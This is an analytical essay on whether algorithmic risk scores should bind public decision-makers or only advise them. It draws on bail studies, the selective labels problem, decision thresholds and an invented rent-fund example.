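# Whether accurate algorithmic decisions should bind public bodies or only advise them

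## How a prediction becomes a public decision, and how much authority it can have

Public bodies in many countries use algorithms when making decisions about individual people. A court may consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, a child-protection hotline may score incoming reports, and a welfare office may use software to check applications against the rules. Each system produces an *algorithmic output*: a score, a classification or a proposed action for one case.

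Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguished two ways of turning the facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another formal procedure combines the facts. Suppose a public body has compared the two on its own cases and found that its system made fewer errors than its staff. It must still decide how much authority to give the system's output. If the output is *binding*, it takes effect as the decision, and the official handling the case may not change it. If it is *advisory*, the official must or may consider it but is free to depart from it.

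The argument for binding output is that people who apply to a public office have an interest in correct decisions, and the office has evidence about which procedure produces more of them. An *override* is an authorised person's decision to depart from the output in a particular case. Unless officials can pick out the cases in which the system errs, their overrides will add more mistakes than they remove, and an applicant's result will also depend on which official handles the case. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, reports a fairly consistent finding from research on aided decisions that a person working with an aid does no better than whichever of the two does better alone.

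The argument for keeping algorithmic output advisory is that accuracy comparisons measure average error in predicting an outcome that somebody chose to record. This doesn't show whether the output suits a particular applicant. An official can learn facts missing from the data, weigh aims other than the predicted outcome, and explain the result to the person affected. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare, advises agencies to treat algorithmic metrics as suggestions rather than mandated outcomes, citing the high uncertainty in such decisions.

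Someone can hold either position while agreeing that the system is more accurate. The dispute is about what follows from that.

### From policy aim to appeal

An invented case shows where an algorithm's output comes from. A city council sets up a rent fund to keep people from losing their homes, with enough money for about one applicant in four. Joan Dunne, who is two months behind on her rent, applies.

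| Step | In the rent fund | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy aim | The council wants fewer households to lose their homes | People choose |
| Target variable | Analysts settle on "a court issues an eviction order within twelve months" | People choose |
| Data | They match five years of old applications to court records | People choose |
| Model | They pick a type of model and the facts it may use; software fits the weights | People choose, then the system computes |
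| Score | From the facts on Dunne's form the model gives 0.31, an estimated 31% chance of an eviction order if she gets no grant | The system computes |
| Threshold | Managers set the cut-off at 0.35, where they expect the money to run out | People choose |
| Proposed action | 0.31 is below 0.35, so the output is "refuse" | The system computes, from options that people wrote |
| Decision | A refusal letter goes out | An officer or the system, depending on the output's authority |
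| Appeal | A review panel hears Dunne's objection | People choose |

The *target variable* is the measurable outcome a system is built to predict, and the *threshold* is the score above which a prediction leads to a particular action. Choosing either one involves value judgments. With a larger budget, the managers might have set the threshold at 0.25, and Dunne would have received a grant with the same score of 0.31.

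The system itself only fits weights, produces a score and compares two numbers. Meyer describes the rest as a series of largely unspecified human decisions, down to how many years of records to include and which cases to throw out as anomalies. Such choices can change results, even when competent analysts start with the same data. In one exercise he cites, 29 groups of analysts used the same data to test whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. The groups used 21 different combinations of explanatory variables. About two-thirds of them found a significant effect in the expected direction, and one-third did not. They were testing a hypothesis, not building a scoring tool, so the exercise gives no estimate of how much Dunne's 0.31 would change if other people built the tool.

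The weakest steps between a prediction and a decision are often the ones that look like formalities. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that prediction-based systems often assume, without stating it, that better prediction of a few outcomes will serve the larger goal. An eviction order is a reasonable proxy for losing one's home, but it misses the tenant who leaves before the hearing and sleeps on a relative's sofa. Predicting a bad outcome is also different from knowing what would prevent it. The paper notes that these systems usually predict what happens under one decision and take the outcome under the alternative as known. In the rent fund, the model estimates who will face eviction without a grant, but the council wants to know whose eviction a grant would prevent, and even a perfectly accurate score would not show that. A household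 at 0.90 may be so deep in debt that it would lose its home even with a grant, while two months' rent might be enough to prevent Dunne's eviction, which the model scores at 0.31.

The decision also depends on the list of possible actions. The fund's software offers only "grant" and "refuse" because its designers listed only those options. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about pretrial decisions, which the technical literature often reduces to "release" or "detain", although a court could also pay for transport to the hearing or send a text message reminder. An officer in the rent fund might ring the landlord and agree a repayment plan, an option the software lacks wherever the threshold on its eviction score is set.

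The value of an appeal depends on which steps in the decision the panel may review. If the panel can only check whether a clerk typed Dunne's income correctly, it can correct only her data. If it can hear evidence about her circumstances, it can reach a different decision on the same score. If it can ask whether 0.35 is a defensible cut-off, or whether eviction orders were the right thing to predict, it reviews the policy as well as her case.

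### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

The rent fund uses a statistical model, but the council would have faced the same choice about how much authority to give its system if it had bought a very different kind.

A fixed-rule system applies criteria that people wrote in advance, such as "arrears of at least two months and income below a set amount". It predicts nothing, so it has no target variable, and it is accurate when it applies the rule correctly. Much benefits software works this way. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that machine learning has no obvious role in such software, which can still go badly wrong. Programmers may mistranslate the policy or fill its gaps with their own judgement, and a form has room only for the facts its designers foresaw. The chapter describes an assessor who, using an automated system that determined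 eligibility for a state-provided caregiver, recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. The entry was correct, but any caseworker who could set the form aside would have seen that it was absurd.

A statistical model takes its weights from data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) explains that a machine-learning system finds patterns in examples, so experts do not have to supply its knowledge. The examples can be outcomes, like the eviction orders, or past decisions by officials. It also describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, used a program to sort applicants after training it on admission files from earlier years. If a model learns to copy officials, and its designers measure success by agreement with those officials, it cannot score as more accurate than they are and is at best more consistent. A claim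 that it is more accurate requires an independent measure, such as what later happened to the applicants.

A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply. It could read Dunne's letter and her landlord's notice and draft a decision with reasons. It can use facts that no form has a field for, which removes one weakness of the fixed-rule system. But its instructions may be a page of ordinary prose ("assess whether this household is at serious risk") that states no target variable. Before the office can claim that the model is accurate, it has to decide whether a correct answer is one that matches the later eviction record, the wording of the rules, or the view of an experienced reviewer.

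Whatever the technology, the office receives an output about one person and must decide whether an official may depart from it. Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), which the federal government had asked for recommendations on algorithmic decisions and AI, similarly treated AI as one variant of algorithmic system, with much the same ethical and legal questions as the others. Meyer agrees that older rule-based decision support involved similar human choices, but adds that people often cannot intuitively understand the results of newer systems, especially deep learning, and have to take them on trust. This matters most to the officers who use the results. They can check a fixed rule against the file in a minute, but have much less to check when a complicated model produces a score.

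### Degrees of authority

Between a number that an official may ignore and a refusal that nobody can reverse there are several intermediate arrangements. In the rent fund they would look like this:

1. **Information only.** The officer sees "0.31" beside Dunne's file, with no proposed action.
2. **Recommendation.** The screen shows "refuse", and nothing happens until the officer enters a decision.
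3. **Default that the officer can change freely.** The refusal goes out on Friday unless she changes it, which takes one click.
4. **Default that the officer can change only with written reasons.** She can still turn the refusal into a grant, but she has to record why.
5. **Binding with appeal.** The refusal goes out and the officer cannot stop it. Dunne can take it to the review panel, which can.
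6. **Binding and final.** The refusal goes out and no panel may replace it. Dunne can apply again next year.

The two terms people usually argue over, "the outcome" and "a recommendation", each cover several points on the scale. The boundary between them lies between written reasons and binding with appeal, because that is where the official handling the case loses the power to change the result. An office that "only uses the score as a recommendation" could be showing its staff a bare number or posting refusals every Friday unless someone intervenes. Under that default, an application is refused if the officer is too busy to open the file. When the output is binding with appeal, the applicant, not the officer, has to get errors corrected, which takes knowing that an appeal is possible and having the energy to pursue it.

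Official descriptions are often too vague to show where a system falls on the scale. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects several. Allegheny County, which uses a screening tool for calls about child welfare, says that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS risk assessment, writes that staff should be encouraged to use their professional judgement and override the computed risk where appropriate. Both statements rule out binding output, but they leave unclear whether the official decides from scratch or starts with a decision the system has already filled in.

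The Data Ethics Commission used a coarser scale with three levels. Algorithm-based decisions are human decisions that draw on calculated information. In algorithm-driven decisions, the output shapes the human decision so strongly that the person has less real ability to decide. Algorithm-determined decisions take effect automatically, with no provision for a human decision in the individual case. The six degrees above describe formal powers, whereas the commission's middle level depends on how much the output influences the person in practice. If the rent fund's rulebook called the output a "recommendation" but the fund gave each officer ninety seconds per file, the decisions would probably count as algorithm-driven. The commission recommended extra safeguards for algorithm-based and algorithm-driven systems because their real influence may be almost as great as that of automatic ones.

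The institution that uses a prediction decides how much authority it has. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) lists decision-making latitude, which can be predictive or prescriptive, among the features of a public-sector algorithm. A council could give the same model, with the same 0.31, any of the six degrees of authority without changing the code. Binding output removes the discretion of the officer who deals with Dunne, but managers can still change the cut-off. Australia's aged care assessment tool, a recent public system with binding output, also involved human discretion, because people designed it before any assessor used it.

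### Accuracy, neutrality and the right to decide

People arguing about how much authority an algorithm's output should have tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the output is accurate, whether it is neutral, and who is entitled to decide.

Accuracy is how well predictions match a record of what happened. If the rent fund's scores are accurate, roughly 31 of every hundred applicants who score about 0.31 and get no grant will face an eviction order within the year. Analysts can check that against court files.

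*Neutrality* has several senses. The two main ones are that the rules apply alike to everyone and that nobody made a contested value choice in writing them. A working program is almost guaranteed to be neutral in the first sense. Court files record evictions but can't show whether evictions were the right thing to count, so they can't establish that the program is neutral in the second.

Whether a body or procedure has the right to make decisions that others must accept is a question of *legitimacy*. The relevant evidence is who authorised the procedure, whether it gives reasons, and whether anyone can challenge it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls accuracy necessary but insufficient, because automation that sidelines reasons, bypasses the public or obstructs review threatens the state's claim to govern even when it makes few mistakes. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*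 also distinguishes legitimacy from equal treatment of groups. It gives the example of facial analysis, where narrowing the gap in error rates between racial groups does not answer people who object to the technology being used for oppression.

The three can occur in almost any combination. A lottery among the fund's applicants would treat them all alike and predict nothing, and the council might still be entitled to hold one. An officer with a statutory power to award grants has that power even if she predicts evictions poorly. A data broker that scored every tenant in the city from shopping records might predict evictions better than both the officer and the model, but it would have no right to refuse Dunne anything.

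So supporters of binding output who show that the system makes fewer errors have answered the question about accuracy, but they still need to argue that accuracy justifies authority. Opponents who show that the target variable contains a contested value choice also need to explain why caseworkers should make that choice instead, since caseworkers have values too and are not elected.

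## What it takes to show that an algorithm is more accurate than people

The argument for making an algorithm's decisions binding starts from the claim that it is more accurate than the officials it would overrule. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made*, reported on psychologists who argued that it could harm society to demand more transparency from "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms than from human experts, whose reasoning is often just as hidden. Young thought this reasonable, but called "yet more accurate" an important qualifier and wanted clear evidence that algorithms are more accurate in hiring, healthcare and punishment.

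Psychologists have been collecting evidence of this kind since the 1950s. It is much harder to get for public decisions, mainly because officials' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or formulas are better at combining psychological data into a prediction. About twenty studies had compared the two by then, according to Grove and Meehl, and Meehl concluded that they strongly favoured formulas. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with making this a central question in applied psychology and defending it against critics who thought the contrast artificial.

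In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. In many of those studies the two methods were about equal. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of them the formula had no substantial advantage. An office might still prefer a formula that only matches its experts, because it is cheaper and gives the same answer every time, but the office couldn't claim that the formula makes fewer errors.

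Most risk scores that courts use today are closer to Meehl's formulas than to modern AI. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool, is a points score built from nine factors, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The PSA's designers seem to have estimated the weights with an ordinary regression and rounded them to whole numbers.

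Studies that validate such tools usually measure how well the score predicts, without testing Meehl's question of whether a person would have predicted better. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that, in a pair of defendants where only one reoffended, the tool gave that one the higher score. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, so the tools rank the wrong person as riskier in roughly three out of ten such pairs. Another review found values from 0.42 to 0.82 for nine sentencing tools, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Most of these scores predict better than guessing, but the figures don't show whether a judge who saw the same defendants would have ranked them better.

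The percentage of correct predictions can mislead even more. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a program that predicts "will not reoffend" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time but is useless to a court.

### Selective labels

To compare a system with judges, researchers need to know what happened to the people both of them assessed. In bail cases, they know this only for some defendants.

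Suppose a court hears 100 defendants who look identical in its records, with the same age, charge and history. The judge releases 60 and jails 40. Of the 60 released, 12 (20%) fail to come back for their hearing. A model trained on these records predicts that such defendants will fail to return 20% of the time. An analyst who checks this prediction against the records finds it exactly right.

The records contain no outcomes for the 40 defendants the judge jailed, because a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a hearing. The judge may have had good reasons to jail them. Perhaps one had no address and another talked about moving out of state. If half of the 40 would have missed their hearings, the true rate for the whole group is 32%, and a court that trusted the model and released all 100 would have 32 missed hearings instead of 12. But if the judge jailed them for an irrelevant reason,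 such as their posture, 20% may be right for everyone. The court's records would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which rate is correct.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome from which a model learns. The problem affects any test of a system on records produced by human decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision process that the new system is meant to improve.

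One shortcut is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) assumed this when they simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool's advice to divert offenders from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call that simulation tentative. The shortcut assumes that judges know nothing useful beyond the score, but whether they do is a large part of what the comparison is supposed to test.

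*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposed a better method, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. For example, two judges might each hear 100 cases, assigned at random so that the two groups are alike. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 13 fail to return. Researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, because they know those people's outcomes and don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. They then treat the 20 people the model rates as riskiest as if they had been jailed. If only 9 of the remaining 70 failed to return, the model has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

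The method can only test how a model would choose additional people to jail. If the model recommended releasing any of the ten whom even the lenient judge jailed, nobody could check whether it was right.

Another problem for these comparisons is what economists call omitted payoffs. Researchers see a judge's decision but not the judge's prediction. A judge may jail a low-risk offender as punishment or to deter others, and an analyst who treats every jailing as a prediction of crime will wrongly count that decision as a prediction error.

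### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to deal with both obstacles, using pretrial decisions in New York City. They chose bail partly because the law limits what judges may consider in setting it, which reduces the omitted-payoff problem. Judges who differed in leniency heard randomly assigned cases, so the researchers could use people released by more lenient judges to estimate how comparable jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they ran the simulation under several assumptions about what the judges might have known.

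Their model was a set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. They estimated that if the court had followed it, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the jail population could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A court could get either gain or part of each, but not both in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. No judge used the model. The figures come from a simulation in which the court follows the model's recommendations, so they estimate what binding recommendations might achieve.

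Much of the improvement comes from the riskiest defendants. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The additional defendants jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of risk rather than just the highest. Judges also gave the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious ones as dangerous.

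The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges at reducing crime. A plausible reason is that the model learned the judges' general policy but not their day-to-day inconsistencies. So a model trained only on officials' decisions can outperform them when researchers score both on later outcomes.

Rambachan (2024) reexamined the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with a statistical model where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. But replacing them in every case "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective", he concluded, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This considerably weakens the argument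 for making algorithmic output binding in general, because judges' systematic errors don't establish that the model should decide all their cases.

A city also can't use the New York result to defend a different tool, because a research model trained on a city's own records may be more accurate than its judges even if a ready-made points score is less accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared PSA recommendations with judges' own decisions in a court where judges chose between release on a signature and a small or large cash bail. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, the PSA misclassified more defendants than the judges did and had a higher rate of false alarms, which suggests that it would impose cash bail on people who did not need it.

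### Accurate at what, and compared with whom

Courts often want to know who will commit another crime, but their records contain only rearrests and convictions. Many crimes never reach the police, and how many do depends partly on how many officers patrol the area. A tool can therefore predict very well where the police will look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates and broken parole conditions more, which depend less on police resources. Choosing what a system should predict is also a value judgment, but even after making that choice, a council would need to know whether its records measure the chosen outcome.

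The comparison must also allow for different attitudes to error. A lenient judge accepts more missed hearings to jail fewer people who would have turned up, and a strict one does the opposite. If a model jails twice as many people as the lenient judge and has fewer missed hearings, it may be stricter without being more accurate. Contraction avoids this problem by comparing the model and the judge at the same release rate.

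The result also depends on which people the algorithm is tested against. Dressel and Farid (2018) gave short descriptions of defendants to members of the public recruited online, who predicted reoffending correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the COMPAS risk score. This seemed to undermine the case for such tools, since untrained people had almost matched one.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. People did well when the experimenters picked out a few useful facts for them and told them after each answer whether they were right. Few judges get feedback like that, and without it people fell further behind the algorithms. The algorithms were also more accurate than people on three other datasets, and when both received a longer list of risk factors.

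Real judges work with much messier information, some useful and some distracting, including police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in the courtroom. An experiment that gives people and the algorithm the same tidy list tests how well people combine facts, which was Meehl's question. But a public office is choosing between its actual staff, who can use anything they find out, and its actual system, which relies on whatever data clerks have entered.

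*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the information available to a judge can differ from the information available to an algorithm. The researchers studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and fitted many simple decision trees to each magistrate's rulings. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions matched none of the trees that fitted well. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions and found that each was explained by an error in the data, charges from outside the county that the dataset lacked, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. A model that used only the database would have missed those details and relied on the incorrect data.

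Magistrates in the same study often disagreed, so it is hard to say what "the judges" would have decided. In similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in his or her own earlier cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from facts missing from the data. Even so, a system that is more accurate than the average magistrate may be less accurate than the best ones, and an office that could identify the best ones might do better to train the others than to adopt the system.

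Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that for each use, governments should compare a digital system with human decision-making as it is, including its fatigue, prejudice, poor memory and groupthink. They are right that the comparison should not be with an ideal judge. But an office that follows their advice must first measure how accurate its own staff are. Without that measurement, it has no basis for saying that its new system is more accurate.

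### An average can hide a group

Suppose the rent fund's money arrives a year late. Nobody gets a grant, so the council can find out which of its first 1,000 applicants face an eviction order without one. The officers and the model each predict this beforehand. Of the applicants, 100 are seasonal workers. The form records last month's income, which is of little use to the model in making predictions about someone who picks fruit from May to October, but the officers ask these applicants when their next contract starts.

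| Applicants | Officers correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with regular income | 630 (70%) | 720 (80%) |
| 100 seasonal workers | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| All 1,000 | 710 (71%) | 780 (78%) |

The model makes 70 more correct predictions overall than the officers. If the council makes the model's output binding for everyone, it gains 90 correct predictions among people with regular incomes and loses 20 among the seasonal workers. If it leaves the seasonal workers to the officers and uses the model for the rest, it gets 800 predictions right, more than either the model or the officers could alone.

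This works only if the office can recognise the group before it decides and has enough past cases to trust the difference. With ten seasonal workers, a score of eight against six could easily be luck. The table also gives every error the same weight, although refusing someone who then loses her home may be much worse than paying someone who would have managed without the money.

The difference could also come from faulty records. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises practitioners to check whether a gap between groups is real before they try to fix it, since biased labels or biased selection can create the appearance of one. Analysts usually can't detect biased labels from existing data alone and may need experts in the field or a new experiment. In the rent fund, seasonal workers move often, so the software that matches applications to court files might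 miss some of their eviction orders and make some of the model's correct predictions look wrong.

In a review of 11 studies cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three of the studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. The review relied mainly on one measure, whether people with the same prediction reoffend equally often in each group. Comparing false alarms across groups might have given a different result.

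### After conditions change

A comparison between an algorithm and people uses past cases, but the office will apply its conclusion to new ones. In Harris County, a 2019 court settlement changed how magistrates decide bail in misdemeanour cases. Until then, a fixed schedule had tied release to what defendants could pay, and many poor defendants stayed in jail. A model trained on cases from those years would have learned mostly from defendants with money, because they were the ones who were released and had outcomes to record. Manchanda and colleagues used only cases from 2020 onwards in their study.

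Smaller changes can also make a tool less accurate. If a court starts sending text reminders and more people turn up, a previously well-calibrated score will overstate the risk that someone misses court. Moving a tool to another place can cause the same problem, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judge the evidence too weak to say how existing tools would perform outside the settings where researchers tested them.

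Making the output binding also removes the evidence that would show whether the system is still accurate. Contraction works because some judges release people whom others would jail. Once every defendant above the threshold is jailed automatically, nobody can observe how any of them would have behaved if released, and no judge's decisions remain for comparison. The court would see only its mistakes about the people it released. To keep testing the system, it would have to let some judges decide without it or release a few high-scoring defendants at random. Random release would be hard to justify to the victim if one of those defendants committed a crime. When the output is advisory, officials who depart from the recommendation keep producing some of this evidence without anyone planning it.

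### What a language model would have to show

None of the comparisons above involved a language model. Even ordinary machine learning is rare in the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced system in use for criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations give mixed results on whether such methods predict crime better than older formulas. One likely reason is that the inputs, such as age, criminal record and employment, are too few and simple for a complicated model to add much.

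Machine learning improves most on simple formulas when the input is rich, as text is, so there is some reason to expect a language model to predict better than a points score. To show that it also predicts better than judges, researchers would have to give both the same files, ask both for the probability of the same event and then wait for the outcome. They would again face the selective labels problem, since they would have outcomes only for people who were released.

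A much easier test is to give a language model and a group of professionals the same written cases and count how many answers match a key. In medicine, the key can come from a later test or operation that settled the diagnosis. For a legal question, other lawyers have to write the key, so a high score means that the model agrees with those lawyers. Because written cases come with their facts already established, the experiment leaves out the part of an official's job that involves noticing a missing document or an unsure witness. It also does not show what would happen to anyone if the model's answers took effect.

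Agreement with working officials is a poor test of accuracy when they disagree so much with each other. A model that matched one Harris County magistrate's rulings in 76% of similar cases would agree with them as often as they agree with each other, but it might disagree with another magistrate there nearly half the time. The agreement rate would depend mostly on whose rulings the researchers chose.

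### Decisions with no later outcome

Bail decisions are among the easier public decisions to check for accuracy, because a defendant either comes back to court or doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal risk assessment for their review partly for this reason. They contrast it with the legal correctness of an opinion and the right amount of damages, which are very hard to measure.

Many welfare decisions are of the harder kind. Suppose the rent fund's rules exclude anyone who "gave up a suitable home without good reason", and Joan Dunne left a cheaper flat because the man downstairs frightened her. Whether that was a good reason depends on what the rule means and on how much fear a tenant should have to put up with. Later events won't settle it, because she may be evicted after a correct refusal or keep her home after a wrong one. The same is true of whether an injury is serious enough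 for a disability payment, or whether a parent's conduct amounts to neglect.

An office can still automate such decisions by substituting something it can observe. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes an assumption, common even among careful researchers, that a model trained to recognise facts is suitable for exercising judgment. Its examples include courts that use predictions of reoffending to decide on bail, sentences and probation. A prediction may be relevant to a sentence, but even a perfectly accurate one would not establish how long the sentence should be.

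Accuracy is easier to measure for fixed rules such as "income below £1,200 a month", because a benefits office can count how often the program misapplied them and compare that with its staff's error rate. It is harder to measure when the law uses words like "suitable", "reasonable" and "serious", which lawmakers often choose because they could not list all the cases in advance.

For those words, an office has to rely on human reviewers. It can ask several experienced reviewers to decide the same files without seeing the system's answers or each other's. If nearly all of them agree, their answer is a sensible standard, and a system that often disagrees with it is probably wrong. If they split evenly, accuracy scores mean little for either the system or the staff.

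Appeals have their own version of the selective labels problem. A panel has already reviewed those files, which may make them an easier source of evidence, but the panel sees only the cases of people who appealed. If Dunne is wrongly refused and is too worn out to appeal, the refusal will appear in the office's statistics as a decision that nobody overturned.

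## Whether an accurate output is also a neutral one

Supporters of algorithms in government often promise neutrality as well as accuracy. *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) describes this promise as an important reason police forces and criminal courts adopted predictive tools. Officials have well-documented biases, and a calculation from data seems to bypass them. If the promise is sound, a public body that makes an accurate output binding acts only on the facts and takes no side in any political dispute.

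### Four senses of "neutral"

People use the word in at least four senses:

1. Uniform application: the same rule applies to everyone.
2. Impartiality: the preferences of the official who handles the case do not affect the result.
3. Equal error rates: the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group.
4. Value-free design: nobody made a contested value choice in building the system.

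Almost any fixed rule or statistical model gives the same result for the same facts, so another applicant to the rent fund who gives the same facts as Joan Dunne also scores 0.31. (A language model may give two different answers to the same file, so an office would have to test it for this.) But the rule is uniform only across the facts on the form. In a 2020 article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss the principle that similar people should get similar predictions, and note that the main difficulty is defining "similar". Because of the questions its designers chose to ask, the rent fund treats a fruit picker in May and an office worker as alike if they earned the same last month.

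Many people would also call a rule neutral if it ignores race. Kusner and Loftus call this "fairness through unawareness" and explain why it often fails. A parole model may leave out ethnic origin but use the number of previous offences, which can reflect years of biased policing. The designers then have to choose between dropping nearly all their data and keeping data they know are biased.

Binding output can also be impartial, at least towards individual applicants. An officer who dislikes an applicant can't lower her score, unless the officer also decides how to record her answers. But a model that learns from officials' past decisions can reproduce their preferences. And if the output is only advisory, an officer can still act on personal preferences by choosing when to follow it.

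Equal error rates across groups are sometimes possible, but they require trade-offs. Designing a system that decides who gets help or who goes to jail always involves value judgments, however accurate the system is.

### The argument from evidence

People who think that accuracy brings neutrality in every sense rarely spell out why. Their reasoning might run as follows:

1. The score is an accurate estimate of the chance that some event will happen.
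2. Once the score is accurate, the evidence shows which action to take.
3. The event is the one that the public body ought to be concerned with.
4. An accurate score is fair to every group.
5. So the proposed action follows from the evidence alone, and a body that carries it out makes no value judgment.

A court or council can sometimes show that a score is accurate, though this is hard. Even then, the conclusion also depends on the other three premises.

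### How high a score is high enough

Suppose a court uses a score, *s*, that correctly estimates the chance that a defendant will commit a crime if released. The court can err by detaining someone who would not have committed a crime (a false positive, with harm C_FP) or by releasing someone who then commits one (a false negative, with harm C_FN). For simplicity, we assume that detention always prevents the crime and that correct decisions do no harm.

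If the court detains the defendant, it is making a mistake with probability 1 − *s*, so the expected cost is (1 − *s*) × C_FP. If it releases him, the expected cost is *s* × C_FN. Detention is the cheaper option when

*s* × C_FN > (1 − *s*) × C_FP.

Collecting the terms that contain *s* gives *s* × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the court should detain when

*s* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a defendant scores 0.6. If wrongful detention and a missed crime are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the court detains him. If wrongful detention is four times as bad, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 and the court releases him on the same evidence.

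People who work with risk scores disagree widely about these costs. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of the COMPAS score, cites estimates for recidivism tools that instead make a missed reoffender from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. In the formula, those ratios give thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.06. So for every defendant who scores between 0.06 and 0.8, the decision depends on whose view of the costs the court adopts.

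An agency that picks the threshold with the highest percentage of correct decisions is still choosing how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, because that percentage counts them equally. With accurate scores, this leads to a threshold of 0.5, and the agency in effect treats jailing a harmless person and failing to prevent a crime as equally bad.

The formula also works in reverse. A threshold of *t* implies that a missed case is (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a wrongful action. The rent fund's cut-off of 0.35 therefore implies that a missed eviction is about 1.9 times as bad as a grant to someone who would have managed without it. The fund's managers may never have thought about that ratio, because they set the cut-off to fit the council's budget. If a larger budget had allowed a cut-off of 0.25, the ratio would have been three.

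Even a cut-off is only one way of turning scores into grants. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two rules that public agencies commonly use. Under strict ranking, everyone in the highest category gets help before anyone in the next one does. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the budget. Suppose the rent fund has 250 grants for 1,000 applicants and uses their scores to sort them into three categories, and suppose the weighted shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. An applicant's chance of a grant is then:

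| Rule | 200 high-risk applicants | 300 medium-risk applicants | 500 low-risk applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Weighted shares | 62.5% | 25% | 10% |

The scores are equally accurate in both rows. Strict ranking sends the money to the people most likely to face eviction, while weighted shares suit a council that thinks everyone in arrears has some claim on the fund.

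Moon and Guha also show that under strict ranking the ratio between different groups' chances can grow without limit as money gets scarcer, even when the difference between them does not. If the fund's 250 grants fall to 150, the high-risk applicants' chance under strict ranking drops to 75% and the medium-risk applicants' to zero. The gap narrows from 83 percentage points to 75, but the medium-risk applicants go from having one-sixth of the high-risk applicants' chance to having none. An official could use accurate figures to tell the council either that the cut had made the fund more equal or that it had made it less equal.

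### Rudner and inductive risk

Rudner (1953) made the same point about research in general in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, where he argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Customary significance levels in statistics do not remove this choice. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of one kind of mistake, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer that level to 1%.

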